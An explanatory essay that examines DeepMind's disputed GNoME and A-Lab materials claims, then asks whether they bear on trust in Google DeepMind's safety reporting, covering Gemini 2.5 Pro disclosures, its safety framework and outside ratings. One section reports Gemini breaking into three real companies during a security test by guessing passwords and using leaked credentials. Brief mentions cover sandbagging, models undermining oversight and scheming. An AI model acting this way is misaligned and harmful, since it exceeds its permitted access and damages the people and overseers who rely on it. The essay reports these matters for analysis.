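About 1.8 million of the 2.2 million structures therefore dropped off the hull in DeepMind's own calculations. Some of them might still exist, just as diamond lasts indefinitely at room temperature despite being less stable than graphite. Merchant and colleagues noted that GNoME had displaced at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials from earlier databases, and that later finds could displace some of the remaining 381,000 in the same way. They also recalculated a sample with a more accurate version of DFT.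 About 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, compared with 90% in the Materials Project. Among the four-element crystals tested, 87% remained stable.

The 736 come from a January 2023 search of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of experimentally determined structures. Merchant and colleagues found 4,180 usable ICSD structures whose formulas, rounded to whole numbers, matched a GNoME entry, and 736 of these also matched in structure. They considered this a lower bound because their matching was strict. In the blog post, Merchant and Cubuk wrote that outside researchers had created all 736 "in concurrent work". This contradicts the paper's methods section, which reports that only 184 were new since the project began.

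The older matches are still some evidence for GNoME. DeepMind had excluded compositions already in the databases it started from, so GNoME arrived at real crystals without copying them from there. But the 736 matches do not establish Merchant and Cubuk's claim that the predictions "accurately reflect reality". Chemists chose to make these crystals and succeeded, and the ICSD does not record failed attempts, so the matches cannot show what share of the other 380,000 could be made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists 17 GNoME structures that laboratories had recently synthesised, but this list has the same limitation.

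### The wording and the "800 years"

Merchant and Cubuk wrote that DeepMind had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity". In the next sentence they called the 2.2 million crystals "predictions" and the best 380,000 "promising candidates for experimental synthesis". The second sentence is accurate, but nothing in the paper supports the first. DeepMind had not tested whether the crystals were viable for any technology, and the paper's conclusion describes "synthesizability", or whether anyone can make them, as an open problem.

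They also wrote that the discovery was equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. They did not show the calculation, but other figures in the post reproduce it. Computational methods had added 28,000 stable materials in a decade, or 2,800 a year:

2,200,000 / 2,800 ≈ 786 years

380,000 / 2,800 ≈ 136 years

The 28,000 materials were on the convex hull, so the fair comparison is with GNoME's 380,000, which gives 136 years. That figure still depends on which period sets the pace. According to the paper, research outside GNoME raised the number of stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023, and at that pace 380,000 would take roughly 60 years. All of these figures are based on the output of earlier computer searches, which is an odd way to measure "knowledge".

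The overstatement in the blog also appeared in the peer-reviewed paper, where Merchant and colleagues called their result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Anthony Cheetham, a materials scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Nature in October 2025 that this was "a red rag to a bull".

### What two chemists found in the list

Cheetham and his colleague Ram Seshadri went through part of the list by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), they proposed that a predicted material should be credible (somebody could make it), novel (more than a trivial variation on a known compound) and useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

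They began with the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, part of the Materials Project's website. One was TbSmF₃₀, which has far more fluorine than the usual rules of valence allow. Its predicted structure contains fluorine molecules, which the chemists had never seen in a known fluoride. Others closely resembled familiar compounds. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, for example, has almost the same structure as the known phosphate K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, and chemists expect arsenates and phosphates to have similar structures.

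They then drew ten entries at random from the full list, which by then held 384,870. They matched all ten to known structure types in the ICSD, although in nine cases the GNoME version was less symmetrical. Some matches took expertise. For example, to recognize Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ as a version of the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N, they had to treat hafnium, zirconium and niobium as interchangeable.

The full list also included 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up about 11% of the list. A compound of actinium may well be stable, so this objection concerns its usefulness, not DeepMind's calculations.

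Cheetham and Seshadri used symmetry to check the whole list at once. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups by symmetry. A crystal has a centre of symmetry if every atom has an identical partner at the same distance on the opposite side of one point. The four most common groups on GNoME's list all lack such a centre and account for just over a third of the entries. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks one, and it covers about 1% of structures. They called this disparity "a matter of serious concern".

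In the same paper, they also wrote that GNoME's overall compositions were credible, "which gives us confidence that the underlying approach is sound", and that they expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not yet found one. They described the 250 entries as a selective look for obvious faults, not a fair sample. The random sample was fair but had only ten entries, all of which matched known structure types. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with up to 26% of the list, or about 100,000 entries, having new structure types.

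Merchant and colleagues had reported 45,500 new structural prototypes, so the two groups disagree sharply about novelty. How GNoME places similar elements may explain much of the gap, because software can count a rearrangement of near-identical atoms as a new prototype.

### Ordered in the calculation, mixed in reality

In GNoME's entry for TbSmSeO₂, for example, the terbium and samarium ions each have their own set of positions. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius, 0.92 and 0.96 Å. Cheetham and Seshadri argued that in a real crystal they would almost certainly share the same positions at random, a condition known as disorder. The average structure would then have a centre of symmetry and match that of La₂SeO₂, a compound that chemists described in 1960.

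The reason is entropy, a measure of how many arrangements the atoms can take. At temperature T, a crystal tends to minimise its free energy, E − TS, where E is its energy and S its entropy. If two kinds of ion share their positions equally and at random, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per ion, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, a plausible temperature for making such a compound, this is 76 meV per metal ion. Two of the five atoms in the formula are metals, so the reduction is about 30 meV per atom. For the ordered version to be more stable, its energy would have to be lower by at least that much, which is unlikely for two such similar ions. But GNoME's DFT calculations apply to absolute zero, where the entropy term vanishes, so even a tiny energy advantage puts the ordered crystal on the hull.

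*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common the problem is. The team trained a neural network on ICSD structures to predict from a compound's formula whether different elements would share positions. The network was right for 90% of the test compounds. It classed 80% to 84% of GNoME's compounds as disordered, compared with 39% to 47% of those in the Materials Project. It also classed nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries as disordered.

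Nature reported that the estimate applied to the 380,000 compounds DeepMind had highlighted. Jakob and colleagues ran the network on a later release of 554,054 structures, which includes crystals within 1 meV per atom of the hull. They also warned of significant uncertainty, because GNoME's compounds differ so much from those in the training data. Still, even the Materials Project's share is about half of GNoME's, and there are good chemical reasons to expect more disorder in GNoME, which has many compounds of four or more elements. They added that databases such as GNoME remain "invaluable resources", since the ordered version of a crystal can give a rough idea of the disordered one's properties.

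A disordered compound can still be new. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, searched the ICSD for known disordered crystals from which a GNoME structure could be derived by sorting the atoms into separate positions. They found such a crystal for only 0.73% of the 50,000 GNoME structures they sampled. This is a lower bound, because chemists have explored few of the element combinations in GNoME and the ICSD can't list crystals that nobody has made. The two results are consistent if most GNoME compositions are new but many of the structures are wrong in detail.

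Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, raised a related objection about duplicates. His group's method gives each crystal a unique geometric code, which lets a computer recognise the same structure in differently written files. It flagged 1,224 pairs of crystals in the GNoME database, according to an article reposted on an investors' forum as *OT: AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*. Even if every pair were redundant, removing the duplicates would shorten the list by well under 1%. Kurlin also argues more broadly that near-duplicates are common because GNoME seems to replace atoms in existing structures rather than producing new ones. The GNoME paper partly supports this, since Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 stable crystals to partial substitutions in other crystals. A substituted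 crystal can still be a new compound, but it is a smaller discovery than a new type of structure.

New structure types are rare. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026), Zhang, Lee and colleagues, including Kurlin, reported one they had found by experiment. They argued that AI models had so far produced new compositions within known structural families. They tested two generative models on their crystal, and neither found the right structure, but they did not test GNoME.

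### A-Lab

DeepMind's post also promoted a second *Nature* paper, by a team that was led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and included Merchant and Cubuk. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. Software trained on published syntheses chooses the ingredients and temperatures, and other software identifies the products from the X-ray patterns. In 17 days A-Lab reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds. It tried 355 recipes, of which 37% worked, so a predicted structure gives less guidance on how to make a material than Merchant and Cubuk implied by calling it a "recipe".

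The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team checked their stability against DeepMind's data. Merchant and Cubuk presented the result as evidence that a robotic laboratory could rapidly make new materials, and wrote that A-Lab had synthesised "more than 41" of them.

Robert Palgrave of University College London soon objected that A-Lab had misidentified some products and that others were already known. He, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and others published a longer critique in *PRX Energy* in March 2024, which concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In many cases the target was an ordered crystal, and they argued that the product was its known disordered version. Yamazaki and colleagues later checked 35 of the reported successes, using computation and the critique, and counted 22 with a known disordered version. For three of these, Leeman's group had suspected that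 a disordered version existed but had not identified it. The predicted structure of MgTi₂NiO₆, one of the 22, keeps the metals apart, but the product looked more like a known crystal in which they mix.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, rejected the critique. He told Nature that A-Lab had made the compounds it claimed to have made, without any information on how to synthesise them. He added that researchers usually count a disordered version of a predicted crystal as a success. This is a reasonable defence of A-Lab as a test of automated chemistry, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty if somebody had already made the disordered version.

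*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". Their manual reanalysis of the X-ray data, which outside reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. They removed the 41st compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

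The explanation has a basis in the original paper, which defined its targets as "new to the lab". But Szymanski and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, which would make them new to science as well. The correction withdraws the claim that made A-Lab newsworthy but leaves a respectable technical result of 36 successes from the 57 remaining targets.

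The correction does not cover the GNoME paper, and there is no sign that *Nature* has corrected or retracted it. In April 2026, Yamazaki and colleagues cited the A-Lab paper under its new title and the GNoME paper under its original title, with no note of a correction or retraction.

### DeepMind's replies

A DeepMind spokesperson answered the critics in Nature's October 2025 feature by pointing out that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. The spokesperson also said that GNoME had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds, which might be useful in optoelectronics or energy storage. The caesium compounds are far fewer but are better evidence, because the predictions helped chemists make something new.

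Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who has since left DeepMind to found the company Periodic Labs, accepted that many of GNoME's ordered structures would probably be disordered in reality. He said the system's main purpose was to point researchers towards compounds that deserve further study. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project and worked on A-Lab, thought that researchers who did not adopt such methods within a couple of years would fall behind. Jonathan Godwin, who left DeepMind in 2022 to found another AI materials company, believed in the technology but found it "pretty implausible" to call 2.2 million things that nobody had synthesised new materials.

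## Have these disputes affected trust in DeepMind's safety claims?

A reader who concluded that DeepMind's "millions of new materials" was an exaggeration might plausibly also discount what the lab writes about the safety of its models, but an overstated announcement doesn't prove that anyone trusted the lab less afterwards. Better evidence would be critics who cited the scientific disputes as a reason to doubt the safety claims, or a survey that tracked trust in the lab before and after the disputes.

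The hypothesis also assumes that both kinds of claim reach people through the same channel, which is only partly true. In May 2024 DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities in AI models, on the same blog where it had posted about GNoME. But the best-documented dispute over the lab's safety reporting concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google announced on its corporate blog. Google publishes detailed safety results in separate documents.

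### What Google had promised

On 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Google, had agreed to voluntary commitments on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I). They promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society (paragraph VII). They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

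These promises set no deadline for publishing results and do not require outside testing. But paragraph VIII has no exception for commercial secrets, and the words "if at all" suggest that a company that used no outside testers should disclose that too. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. It had agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

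### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". But Google had opened the model days earlier to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

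The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, put it at six pages, while TIME counted eight. It did not mention outside testing, according to the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

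On 28 April Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations. It reported that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google later changed the model's label in the card from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". Since Google could evidently write a card for an experimental model, the label is a weak excuse for releasing one without a card.

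PauseAI UK's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August with the signatures of 60 UK parliamentarians, called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It now has 63 signatories, including MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

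A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and said Google's models undergo rigorous checks as part of development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release. Google named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME did not report when they had access.

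Google's reply was easy to misread because most people would expect a check that forms part of "development" to come before public release, and the institute's came after. Even so, Google did not clearly break a promise. The Seoul text leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgment, and the only governments it singles out are "home governments", which for Google means the United States.

Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. It named its testers five months after the release. PauseAI therefore accused Google of violating paragraph I in spirit and paragraph VIII explicitly. Google could answer that paragraph VIII commits it to explaining its general process, not to listing the testers for each model. That reading fits the text, but it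 would make the paragraph much less useful for judging a particular release.

### The critics' reasons

The letter criticizes Google for publishing its safety documents late, putting too little in them and refusing to say who had tested the model. It does not mention chess, proteins or crystals. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, called the model card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom" as companies hurried their models to market. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also blamed competition. She told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market first and look into its safety later. Neither mentioned DeepMind's scientific announcements in the remarks that Fortune published.

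The campaigners took DeepMind's claims about its technology at face value. PauseAI described Gemini 2.5 Pro as arguably the most capable model any company had released. The letter cites Hassabis's forecast that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at any intellectual task, may arrive within five years. The campaigners were alarmed because they believed the technology was powerful, and they would have had less reason to worry if they had thought DeepMind habitually exaggerated its results.

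Companies with no comparable history of disputed scientific announcements drew the same criticism. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it when the letter came out. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with Gemini. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

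The letter is also limited as evidence about trust in general, because PauseAI's volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign it. Sixty politicians endorsed its complaint, but their signatures don't show whether they had trusted DeepMind more before the GNoME or AlphaFold disputes.

### The safety framework and later reports

Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since May 2024, and the latest version it lists is 3.1, from 17 April 2026. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks that are significant but not severe. One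 applies to models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control.

DeepMind's staff run early-warning tests and set alert thresholds that should show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body, identified in the framework only as "the appropriate governance function", must accept that argument before DeepMind releases the model.

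Under these rules, DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Low-risk deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, are exempt, but this exception would be hard to apply to a release on the scale of March 2025. Publishing the results is a separate matter. The main promise in the framework's section on disclosure is that DeepMind will "aim to" inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, whereas PauseAI UK had asked for a publication timetable.

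Google now publishes much more than it did in April 2025. It produced a separate report on how it had assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the framework. In its analysis of weapons risks, Google called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on independent external testing. Google also looked at whether the model could tell that it was being tested and deliberately underperform. It found that AI had automated some parts of AI research without significantly speeding up the whole process. Google also promoted its safety work on its corporate blog, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026).

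These reports largely answer the complaint that the documents lacked detail. They provide less evidence about whether Google's tests were good enough, because Google chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results.

### An independent rating

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. They gave DeepMind a C, with a score of 2.01, where an A is worth 4.0. DeepMind came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and had also received a C the previous winter. Its best mark was a B- for information sharing, the area closest to the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. Its worst was a D for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for AI that could threaten human survival.

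Reviewers objected that DeepMind had no formal audit and that it was unclear who could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives. One wrote that DeepMind had in effect voided its framework's earlier commitments to pause development.

The institute also concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, making their stated commitments a poor guide to what they do. This is close to the hypothesis about hype, but the institute compared executives' statements about safety with their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, and its indicators do not include past scientific claims. The index also cannot show whether people believe DeepMind, because it grades safety practices, not public trust. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and "must assume official reports are truthful".

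The reviewers used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so the grade does not reflect two later events. In August, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Critics feared the team would lose access and independence. Google also admitted that Gemini had broken into real companies.

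### The 2026 break-ins

Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini entered three companies' computer systems in May 2026 during a test run by Irregular, a security firm. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but the company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally given the model internet access. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found login details in a public repository and used them to reach protected systems. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, added that it had reportedly retrieved no information.

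Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar cases that summer. In the full headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accused Google of keeping the matter quiet "for months". Nearly four months had passed since the end of May, but Irregular said it notified the companies whose models were involved only in late July. If Google first learned of the break-ins then, it kept quiet for about seven weeks. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

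This delay is a more direct reason to doubt Google's safety reporting than the disputes over AlphaZero, AlphaFold or GNoME. Google had information about a safety failure, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. Sabin compared Google's conduct with that of other AI companies, not with DeepMind's earlier announcements.

### What outsiders can check

Overstating a discovery and under-reporting a risk are different failures. Specialists can compare an overstated claim with the evidence, but when a company publishes too little about a risk, or publishes it too late, they may not know what is missing. Different people and pressures may also be responsible. Critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release blamed a race between companies to ship products, which has little to do with how materials scientists describe a list of crystals.

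There is still a reasonable argument for connecting the two. Both failures make the company look better than it should, so a reader who sees self-interest behind the GNoME wording might expect it in a safety report too. A closer parallel is DeepMind's habit of announcing results before outsiders can fully examine them, as when it held back AlphaFold 2's code and most of AlphaZero's 2017 games. People also had to take the company's word about Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety for a while.

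Outsiders eventually tested the scientific claims. Volunteers copied AlphaZero's method, CASP's assessors scored AlphaFold's predictions, and two chemists checked part of GNoME's list. Safety tests are much harder to repeat, because some involve dangerous information about weapons and others require a version of the model without its safeguards, which the company does not release. Anyone can try to make the public version misbehave, but that does not show what the model could do without safeguards or how the company uses it internally. Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro because the first model card contained so few results. Google said it had tested the model before release, but the card did not contain enough information for outsiders to tell who was right.

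Independent reviewers can help if a company gives them enough information. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while evading oversight. They raised new concerns that affected how widely the argument applied and how useful it was for making decisions. According to a comparison of companies' testing by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatories cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model's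 internal activity.

Until such reviews are routine, people who cannot check a safety claim have to rely largely on the company's reputation. Hype could damage that reputation, but it also depends on DeepMind's successes. Far more people have probably heard of the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold than of the dispute over GNoME's crystals. The three announcements may therefore have raised overall trust in the lab, including trust in safety claims that have little to do with its skill at predicting proteins.
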